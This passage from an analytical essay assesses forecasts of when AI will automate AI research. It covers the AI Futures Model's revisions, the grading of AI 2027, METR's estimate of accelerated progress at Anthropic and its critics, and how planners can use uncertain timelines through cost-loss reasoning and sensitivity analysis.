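With Kokotajlo's inputs (an uplift of 2 now, 20 at AC, and a five-month doubling time), the three-parameter uplift model puts AC in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time, using values from the METR study, the Anthropic surveys and the full AI Futures Model.

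| Input changed | Months to AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC | 25 | September 2028 |

The threshold for AC, which nobody can observe yet, has the smallest effect on the forecast, and raising it by more than half adds only four months. This is an advantage over extrapolating the time horizon. But the forecast is sensitive to the present uplift, because the growth applies to the excess over 1. An uplift of 2 is less than twice an uplift of 1.2, but its excess is five times as large. The METR study and the Anthropic surveys therefore give forecasts about twenty months apart. Better studies of how much AI helps engineers today could settle much of this difference, whereas nobody can yet run a study to find out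 what time horizon amounts to AC.

The full model uses the same evidence in a more complicated way. The forecasters adjust the automation curve until it matches the present uplift and its doubling time, then find the level of effective compute at which AI can do all the coding. The uplift at AC becomes a result of the model. The doubling time shortens as automation nears its ceiling.

For the revenue anchor, the forecasters relate a leading AI company's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points, and scores have lately risen about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they guess a company would have when it reaches AC. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on things other than ability, such as how much computing power a company devotes to serving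 customers. They give uplift the most weight, although all three anchors produced similar dates for AC.

Each forecaster adjusts the model's output by hand before publishing a forecast. Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, which seemed overconfident, so Halstead lowered it to 60%. Lifland adds time for mistakes nobody has found yet. These adjustments are sensible, but they make a test of the published dates partly a test of the forecasters' judgement. To judge the model itself, an evaluator needs its unadjusted output.

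### What the models leave outside

Both Kwa and the AI Futures Project take the growth of computing power as given, but it depends on how much investors decide to spend. In August, Halstead said the project had not updated its figures for computing power and staff since December, and expected more spending than those figures implied. Sarma and colleagues report that large technology firms were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, which some people read as a sign that the firms expect transformative AI soon. They warn against relying too heavily on this sign, because the biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts and some firms may spend mainly out of fear of falling behind a rival.

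The forecasters also leave out training data, implicitly assuming that it improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks a data shortage would delay AC a little, at least where synthetic (AI-generated) data is hard to rely on. The AI Futures Model also does not represent AI improving the design of chips or the factories that make them, which would make takeoff faster. To allow for this, Halstead caps the length of takeoff in each run, choosing at random between two years, five years, ten years and no cap.

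The forecasts exclude government action by design. Anyone who needs to predict when AC will actually arrive has to estimate separately how likely governments are to intervene and how much delay they would cause.

Forecasts can also change what they forecast. A prediction of an aquifer's water level does not affect the aquifer directly, but farmers who believe it might pump less. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning target, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their competitors to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

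AI forecasts could work the same way, by attracting money and talent to a field that people expect to succeed soon. They could also have the opposite effect, if an alarming date persuades a government to slow development. The people who build AI pay attention to these forecasts. Within weeks of publishing *AI 2027*, its authors reported almost a million visitors to their website and a talk at OpenAI, one of the companies whose progress they were forecasting. The AI Futures Project also publishes proposals for slowing AI development, and it hopes its model can help predict their effects.

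A forecast is harder to check afterwards if publishing it changed how much computing power companies bought. An evaluator could enter the companies' actual purchases into the old forecasting model, much as Hausfather and colleagues corrected for emissions. That would test the model's equations, but it would not show how much the companies would have bought without the forecast.

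## How the forecasts have fared so far

No company has yet reported an AI that meets the definition of an Automated Coder (AC) or a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), so nobody can compare a forecast date with the real one. Evaluators can gather less direct evidence by rerunning an old model with newer inputs, checking the forecasters' short-term predictions, asking why the forecasters changed their dates, and measuring how much AI already speeds up research.

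### An old model with newer inputs

Davidson's 2023 model gave a date of around 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. If computing power and software efficiency grow faster, at rates closer to those forecasters have seen since, the same equations give a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

This resembles the correction that Hausfather and colleagues made to old climate projections, but it establishes less. They could compare the corrected projections with the warming that thermometers had recorded, whereas AGI has no recorded date. The rerun does show that Davidson's date depended heavily on growth rates that were too low. It does not support his equations, because almost any model in which AI arrives at a threshold of effective compute would shift in the same way. Suppose that in early 2023 AGI needed a billion times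 more effective compute than the best system had used. If AI gave no help to AI research at all, the wait would be

years = log(10^9) / log(g)

where g is the yearly growth factor. With g at 3.3, the wait is 17.4 years and AGI arrives in 2040. With g at 13, the rate Kwa assumed for early 2026, it is 8.1 years and AGI arrives in 2031. A model without a feedback loop therefore moves about as far as Davidson's did, and the rerun gives no reason to think that his feedback loop is realistic.

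Software progress is also awkward to correct. Emissions are an input to a climate model, but Davidson's model is supposed to calculate how fast software improves from the research that goes into it. Entering a faster rate by hand partly overwrites the model's output, which removes one of the few chances to find errors in its equations.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included predictions for the rest of that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, gave each measurable prediction a pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A pace of 1 means that events kept to the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means that progress was half as fast. The table lists the main predictions.

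| Metric | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two conflicting curves | 1.04 or 0.66 of the predicted pace |
| Speedup of AI software research from AI | Rising through 2025 | Behind pace |
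| Computing power | Continued rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The time horizon has two grades because the forecasters had published a graph with an error in it. It was slightly ahead of schedule compared with a central run of their April 2025 model, but a third behind the curve that readers saw. The grade for research speedup has a similar problem, since Lifland and Kokotajlo were comparing one of their own estimates with another. That grade was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speedup, so AI started from further back than the scenario assumed.

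Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the grades by category and got between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the method, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. This method gives more weight to categories with many predictions, and they considered it worse. They also found most of the qualitative predictions on pace. For example, the scenario had said that AI agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to win widespread use while specialised coding agents began to transform programming.

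In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence spans 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the grade of 0.65 would put the takeoff 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo got the same dates, then moved them to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected the growth of computing power and staff to slow.

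The estimate has since risen. A note added in July put it closer to 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%. At 90%, the takeoff would begin around March 2027, nine months sooner than at 65%. These calculations all assume that a single number can describe how far events lag behind the scenario. If revenue keeps to the schedule and bug-fixing does not, the average describes neither accurately. The pace of ordinary progress in 2025 is also weak evidence of how sharply progress will speed up once AI does more of the research.

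### Four revisions in a year

The AI Futures Project revised its dates four times between December 2025 and November 2026. The table gives the median dates of two of its forecasters, except in the last row, which gives the year both now think SAR will probably arrive.

| Revision | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 | A new model |
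| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | A faster trend in time horizons, and for Kokotajlo a lower threshold for AC |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added as anchors |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed |

The December revision put AC three to five years later than the previous model had. Little of this change came from news about AI; the forecasters had mostly changed their minds about how much AI would speed up research before it took over coding, and their new equations gave a smaller speedup. Titotal had complained that the old model implied AI was already speeding up research by an implausibly large amount. The range of dates from the old model's runs did not reflect how much a change in the equations could move the forecast.

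In April the evidence was mostly about AI. AI Futures Project forecasters cited the faster trend in time horizons and the annualised revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to the continued predictions of researchers at AI companies that automated research was close.

The forecasts changed less in August, when Lifland's median moved by about six months and Kokotajlo's by about seven. The ranges stayed wide. Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

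### METR's estimate of the present speed

The forecasters made their largest revision after an outside group, METR, reviewed Anthropic's internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The review ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

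The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on an Anthropic model card, explains that the index relies on item response theory, a method psychologists use to score exams. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that

P(success) = σ( ability − difficulty )

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Kwa's model. Analysts estimate the ability of every AI system and the difficulty of every test together, so they can place two systems on one scale even if the systems took different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 systems and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To detect acceleration, the analysts plot the scores over time, fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date, and divide the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one.

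With the break in October 2025, METR's ratio was about 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that Anthropic had made almost two years of progress at its earlier rate in one year. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only uncertainty in each system's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data again underdetermine the answer. The scale has no natural unit, so an analyst who stretches its upper end makes recent progress look faster without any change in what the systems can do.

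The headline figure also reflects judgement and non-public evidence. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate near 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

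Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore see where the gaps are but cannot judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

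The redactions matter less for the claim that Anthropic has sped up, because other evidence points the same way. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared several curves by how well each predicted data held back from the fit. Three of four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration. The researchers attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But a company can invent a better kind of model without much help from AI, so this evidence supports the claim of acceleration but not METR's explanation for it. Anthropic's redactions include the reasons for the 80% figure.

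### What the sceptics dispute

Anthropic's progress may not have been typical. When METR included systems from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make the estimate too high. Alternatively, its systems may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, in which case the figure for all developers would be the misleading one.

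Another doubt is whether the speed will last. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the released systems alone could be read as showing a single jump, at the system called Mythos, with no lasting change in speed. But he argues that the unreleased systems in METR's data make that explanation hard to maintain. Including the newest of them raised the ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is good evidence against a one-off jump, although outsiders have no access to most of those systems.

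The sharpest disagreement is about AI's share of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but experiments are a different use of computing power. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for experiment compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

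A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose the company doubles both research labour and research compute, so that software progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would have raised progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, which is 46% of the gain. Doubling compute alone would have produced 37%. The remaining 17% comes from having both, and there is no rule for dividing it between them. If the company bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, one could fairly credit AI with the whole gain. Tadepalli's figure is more useful for predicting what would happen if a government restricted research compute than for judging how fast Anthropic is progressing.

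Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reasons in the other direction, from a doubled pace of AI progress to the labour it would require. Software is only one source of progress, so it would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Experiments matter about as much as labour, so labour would have to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Sustaining the pace would take still more labour, because the easy discoveries are made first. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that researchers would need a speedup of roughly tenfold, with much uncertainty.

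In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff had given a similar estimate, saying on average that the best internal system made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, recommending that Anthropic change its framing, enlarge its sample and offer finer answer options. The match between ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks, because both figures depend on Anthropic's data and Cotra's could easily have been five or twenty.

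Experiments could settle some of this. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speedup doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity. But the study covered a single task with a clear measure of success, and it compared two AI systems, so it doesn't show how fast people would have worked without AI.

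### From the estimate to a date

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast. They estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. A rough calculation gives the same figure:

speed due to AI = 1 + share × (total speed − 1)

With the total at 1.9 and AI's share at 80%, this comes to 1.72. It falls to 1.45 if AI's share is 50%, and to about 1.3 if the share is 80% but the total is the 1.4 for all developers. Their August model had given a speedup of 1.7 by November 2026 a chance below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which produced the fastest progress.

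They then forecast SAR in several ways.

| Method | Forecast of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
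| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can keep accelerating | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method calibrates the model. The forecasters kept its equations and parameter ranges but discarded every run in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 in November. Few runs remained, so this forecast relies on cases that are unusual for the model. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later, because most of the remaining runs had been accelerating faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 implies.

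Efforts to find out why the August model went wrong were inconclusive. A model's match with the present therefore gives little assurance about its forecast, as with the refitted groundwater models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, did not move as far. Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below half and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mowshowitz was also impatient with people who were surprised by the report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this sort of acceleration for months.

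### Learning or instability

A forecaster who revised in response to METR's estimate would deserve more trust than one who ignored it, so frequent revision is not a fault in itself. But forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to move their forecast earlier next month, they should move it now. After December, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier three times in a row. Three moves are too few to show a bias, since three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time.

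Mowshowitz is in effect claiming that some of these moves were predictable, and the claim has some merit. He points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in a system card, a document it publishes with a new AI system. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. The forecasters could not have read the private version, but they could have given more weight to the public one, which appeared around the time of their August update. However, an AI company about to sell shares has a commercial interest in appearing to move fast. METR did not share that interest, so its estimate was more useful to the forecasters.

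The reasons for the revisions are more informative than their number. In April and November the forecasters were responding to new measurements, which can reasonably be called learning. In December they were responding to arguments about their own equations, and they reduced the effect of AI on research before full automation. If METR is right, that change went the wrong way, because a year later it found the effect to be much larger than the forecasters had expected. Titotal's criticism of the old model may still have been sound, since the model had overstated the speedup in 2025, but correcting that error did not guarantee a better forecast of later years.

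The August model did well enough on dates but worse on the speed of research. Kokotajlo gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, and SAR during 2027 would still fall within the published ranges. On research speed, if METR's estimate is right, the evidence would favor any rival model that had given a 1.7-fold speedup a 20% chance over Kokotajlo's version by more than five to one. If the true speedup from AI is only 1.3, which was the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026, the result is much less surprising.

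The revisions also give a rough measure of the model's uncertainty. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved years later with the December change of model, then about two years earlier by August. Anyone who had treated any one of these medians as accurate to within a year would have found it out of date within months.

### When agreement is evidence

The forecasters have often been reassured when different estimates agree. In August, all three ways of estimating the effective compute that AC requires gave similar dates, and Lifland and colleagues called this "a somewhat encouraging sign about the robustness of our forecasts". Parker had asked in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) how much confidence such agreement justifies.

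Parker examined several arguments that agreement among models supports a hypothesis. One is that if at least one model in a group is likely to be right about a hypothesis, and all the models agree on it, then the hypothesis is likely to be true. Another is that agreement should raise confidence if the models would be more likely to agree when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Both arguments are valid, but Parker objected that nobody had shown their conditions to hold for the groups of climate models then in use. Those groups were put together from whatever models existed and were not designed to cover the range of plausible alternatives.

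The three anchors do not clearly meet either condition. They differ only in how they set the effective compute at which AC arrives. They share everything else, including the growth of computing power and the equation for research speed, so an anchor could be exactly right about that threshold and the date could still be wrong.

The second condition depends on how independent the three anchors are. Suppose each would point to a certain two-year period 60% of the time if AC is going to arrive then, and 20% of the time if not. Each anchor that points to that period then multiplies the odds of AC arriving in it by 3. If all three do and they are independent, they multiply the odds by 27. If they all depend on the same judgement, the second and third add nothing, and the odds only triple.

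The true number is probably closer to three than to 27. The same few people chose the settings for all the anchors, and Kokotajlo chose the doubling time of uplift partly in deference to Lifland. The correction to the uplift trend used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is also half of the revenue anchor. The methods agreed, but the forecasters' August medians for AC ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, with Halstead's in the middle at January 2029. If changing the forecaster moves the date more than changing the method does, the date depends heavily on the forecaster's judgement.

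The anchors could have agreed even if the parts they shared were wrong. Three months later, the speed of research turned out to be the doubtful part.

The six November forecasts have the same weakness in another form. Most fall in 2027, but nearly all depend on data from Anthropic, and several use the same index or estimate. If Anthropic's recent scores exaggerate its progress, almost all of the forecasts are too early. Earlier in the year, Kwa's more independent model, which uses different equations, had forecast the automation of more than 99% of AI research in late 2032. But that model predates METR's assessment, so part of the gap may be due to what METR learned in between. Rerunning Kwa's model with the new evidence would be a better check than a seventh forecast from the AI Futures Project.

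### The stage nobody has tested

Forecasts of the takeoff stage, after AI has taken over AI research completely, have not been tested directly. The grades for *AI 2027* cover events in 2025, and METR's estimate concerns a company where people still direct the research. That estimate suggests that AI can speed up AI research substantially before replacing the researchers, which is relevant to the start of the feedback loop. It provides little information about how the loop behaves once no human researchers are left.

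Much of the takeoff in the AI Futures Model comes from AI's research taste improving far beyond that of the best humans. In the typical run that Lifland and colleagues kept in November, AI's taste in September 2026 equals that of a median researcher. Even if this is correct, it constrains the taste curve only up to the middle of the human range. Taste could then level off soon after passing the best humans or keep improving for years, and these two paths would give very different takeoffs.

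*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and takeoff may not begin within that year. In February, Kokotajlo expected takeoff to last about one year and Lifland about two. Nothing observed since then could show which forecast is closer, because the first evidence will come from the takeoff itself.

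## Policy uses that tolerate a wrong date

Nobody can yet tell which takeoff forecast is right, but an emergency-planning office doesn't need to know if every credible version of a model leads to the same choice. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for working out when this is the case.

### The cost-loss rule

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, explains the rule, which dates from the early twentieth century. An event such as ice on a road would cause a loss L. Precautions cost C, whether or not the event happens. If the event has probability p, taking no precautions costs p × L on average, so the precautions are worth their cost when

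p > C / L

The threshold C / L varies from user to user. Studies that Richardson cites estimate it at 2 to 5% for orchard owners and 12.5% for winter road gritting. With an 8% chance of damaging weather, an orchard owner should therefore protect the trees, but a road crew should not grit the roads.

Preparing for advanced AI takes much longer than gritting a road, so p has to be the probability that the event arrives within the time preparation takes. If the event arrives later, the office can wait and still be ready. L has to be the loss that preparation would avoid, which may be much less than the total loss, since a half-ready office can prevent only some of the damage.

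Suppose preparation would avoid a loss of 100, in whatever unit the office uses. One version of a timeline model gives a 20% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives within the time preparation takes, and another gives 70%. The table shows what the office should do if preparation costs 2 (a 2% threshold) and if it costs 50 (a 50% threshold).

| Probability of SAR in time | Average loss avoided | Choice at a cost of 2 | Choice at a cost of 50 |
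|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | Prepare | Do not prepare |
| 70% | 70 | Prepare | Prepare |

If preparing costs 2, the office can ignore the disagreement between the two versions, because it should prepare even if the lower figure overstated the probability ninefold. If preparing costs 50, it has to find out which version is closer. On average, it is worse off by 20 if it trusts the 20% and the truth is 70%, and by 30 if it makes the opposite mistake. An evaluator therefore has to check only whether the model puts the probability on the correct side of the threshold, much as the Dutch modellers did with lake levels.

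Richardson notes that the rule assumes people can put numbers on the consequences and care only about their average expense over many occasions. But a government will face the first SAR only once, and it may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster it could not recover from, which would lower its threshold.

The rule explains why a wrong date may be harmless, but not what a doubtful model contributes. Hodges took up that question at RAND in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991), when analysts there relied on models of combat that nobody could properly test. Hodges calls a model bad if data contradict it, or if it is grossly implausible or merely conjectural. Analysts can still use such a model legitimately, for example to organise data or prompt ideas, but each use needs its own test, and accurate prediction is the test only when the purpose is to predict.

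### Contingency planning for early arrival

A contingency plan sets out what a government would do if AI took over AI research sooner than most people expect. Writing a plan, rehearsing it and agreeing who would be in charge take little effort compared with the confusion they might prevent, so they are worth doing unless early arrival is extremely unlikely. The case for planning can therefore hold even if a model's median date is wrong by years.

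In RAND's 2026 study, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want AI planners to do the same, concentrating on scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. The study calls the difference between AI arriving in 2027 and in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That is reasonable for contingency planning, but not for a legislature that has to time a safety rule to the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC).

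Planners still have to decide which scenarios to include. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a set for policymakers by listing 25 factors that could change major decisions and narrowing them to nine, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The think tank discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten types.

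A single judgement can have a large effect in this method, because ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations. CFG ruled out a US-China AI arms race in which AI has not automated AI research, because its researchers thought governments would not treat AI as such an urgent security matter without the rapid gains from automation. A planner who thinks drones or cyberweapons might be enough to start a race would have to add that scenario. CFG acknowledges that judgements of plausibility vary with perspective, and it does not present its scenarios as predictions.

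Hodges would ask whether a numerical model improves on made-up scenarios. In a half-serious comparison, Hodges imagines researchers who prepare briefing charts with the numbers left blank, have a 15-year-old nephew fill them in, and keep the charts for which they can devise a plausible explanation. If these charts prompt as many good ideas as an expensive model does, the nephew is better value. Timeline models should do better than the nephew because some of their inputs are measured and because they show which developments go together. For instance, an early AC usually requires continued fast growth in computing power, so a plan for early arrival should not also assume a collapse in AI investment. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific timeline predictions as a weak one.

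Sarma and colleagues also sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. Robust policies are worth adopting whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through a technology very different from today's. They include hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems, tracking trends in what AI can do, and setting up forums for international coordination. Timeline-dependent policies make sense only if transformative AI arrives early, as with strict near-term safety requirements, or only if it arrives late, as with waiting to see how AI affects jobs. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state their assumptions about timelines openly and to review the policies as evidence comes in.

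By the cost-loss rule, a policy is robust if it is worth its cost under every credible forecast. Some of RAND's robust policies may fail this test under the earliest forecasts. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they describe might not be ready in time if AI arrives within a few years. An evaluation agency that takes four years to staff would avoid little of the loss from an SAR that arrives in 2027. If the agency costs 2 and would avoid a loss of only 5 in that case, the threshold rises from 2% to 40%. Officials who take the early dates seriously should therefore start with whatever they can finish quickly.

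RAND says that language models did the primary drafting of its study from outlines by its researchers, who then checked and revised the text. The researchers found invented citations and overstated claims, which they say they corrected. RAND calls the study a synthesis, and it offers no new data, so its advice is only as good as the arguments for it, which a reader can examine. Readers have another reason to examine those arguments because the drafting models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose progress the study discusses.

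Timeline models are adequate for deciding whether to have a contingency plan and for helping to write one. The evidence for this use doesn't depend on any one model. Kwa's separate model and Mowshowitz's more cautious judgement both put the chance of an early SAR well above a threshold of a few percent. That chance would be negligible only if nearly all the forecasters were badly wrong in the same direction.

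### Choosing which indicators to monitor

A government that cannot predict the date can still watch for signs that AI research is speeding up, and it can use a model to decide what to measure. The model's parameters can be rough, as long as the quantities measured affect the outcome.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a model in this way. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if staff and computing power stopped growing. Their basic condition is

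direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The direct effect is the influence of past discoveries on the next one, and is usually well below 1. The part in brackets is the feedback loop. If the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of AI ability on research is 0.5 and the remaining effect is 0.8, the total is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8 and progress slows. If the effect of AI ability on research rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.04 and progress would accelerate.

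From existing data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to sustain an acceleration. A rough estimate based on engineers' reported speedups is that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Both numbers could be quite inaccurate, but the gain per point is worth watching whether the true threshold is 12% or 20%.

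They also list what AI companies could measure and safely publish. The biggest unknowns are how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how companies divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of technical advances.

The AI Futures Model shows the value and the risk of choosing indicators this way. Its August version gave specific odds for how much AI would speed up research, so METR's assessment exposed its error within months. But the project's first version relied heavily on time horizons, which are now hard to measure for the best systems. A government that had tracked only time horizons would now have trouble telling whether AI was still improving.

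Modellers can also leave out something important. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI companies optimise their systems, from broad abilities, which affect the rest of the economy. The narrow ones could improve quickly with little effect elsewhere, so a labour ministry should also track adoption and wages. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect indicators for this reason. They add that AI companies hold the most informative data but may be reluctant to release it on their own because doing so could help competitors or invite regulation. They suggest joint commitments or agreements that governments help to arrange.

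With those precautions, the models are adequate for choosing indicators, though not necessarily for deciding which readings should trigger a policy automatically. Adding an unnecessary indicator does little harm, so the greater danger is missing an important one.

### Finding the unknowns that matter most

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a model's result changes when its inputs change. A research funder can use it to decide what to measure first. Oreskes and colleagues thought guiding further study was the main value of models, and this use doesn't require the forecast to be right.

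In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks and asks when software improvements alone could keep accelerating progress. In the model, AI gains capability by learning to do a larger share of the tasks, and efficiency by doing more work per unit of computing power on tasks it already performs. Both have to improve fast enough, because with efficiency gains alone the remaining human tasks hold research back, and with capability gains alone a fixed stock of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

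The efficiency test passes more narrowly than the capability test. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, 0.92 by 0.86, and gets 1.07, where anything above 1 passes. The equivalent ratio for capability is 3.45. Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates, and 49% of the draws passed both tests.

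Tadepalli says this 49% is not the probability of an accelerating takeoff. The figure is mainly useful as a starting point for finding where the uncertainty comes from. Learning the exact growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the variance in the result. The uncertainty left would, on average, be about that of a coin that lands heads 84% of the time. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%, and the remaining 31% depends on how efficiency growth combines with the others. Takeoff accelerated in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of ten.

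This makes a good case for measuring efficiency in the best current systems, but the ranking covers only what is in Tadepalli's model, which includes the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out the computing power that experiments need. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines a central question about experiments, which is how far extra mental work can substitute for them. Two versions of the analysis gave opposite answers. AI labour could largely replace computing power in the first version, but hardly at all in the second, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. In that second case, a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration.

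Which unknowns matter most also depends on what is being predicted. In Tadepalli's analysis, learning the growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty about acceleration, but in the AI Futures Model, the date of AC depends heavily on whether time horizons accelerate, as METR found. A funder who used only Tadepalli's ranking to decide what would help predict AC might neglect one of the most important unknowns.

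Sensitivity analysis is adequate for listing things to measure, provided that the funder includes the leading unknowns from several differently built models. If the ranking is wrong, the funder has paid for a study that mattered less than expected, which is a small loss. Sensitivity analysis is not adequate for justifying putting the whole budget into the top item on one list.

### Countering the assumption that fast change can be ignored

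Many institutions make no plans for advanced AI, in effect treating its early arrival as too unlikely to matter. A model can challenge this assumption by showing that ordinary-looking inputs lead to early arrival. Its predicted date can be badly wrong, because it only has to show that the probability of early arrival is too high to ignore.

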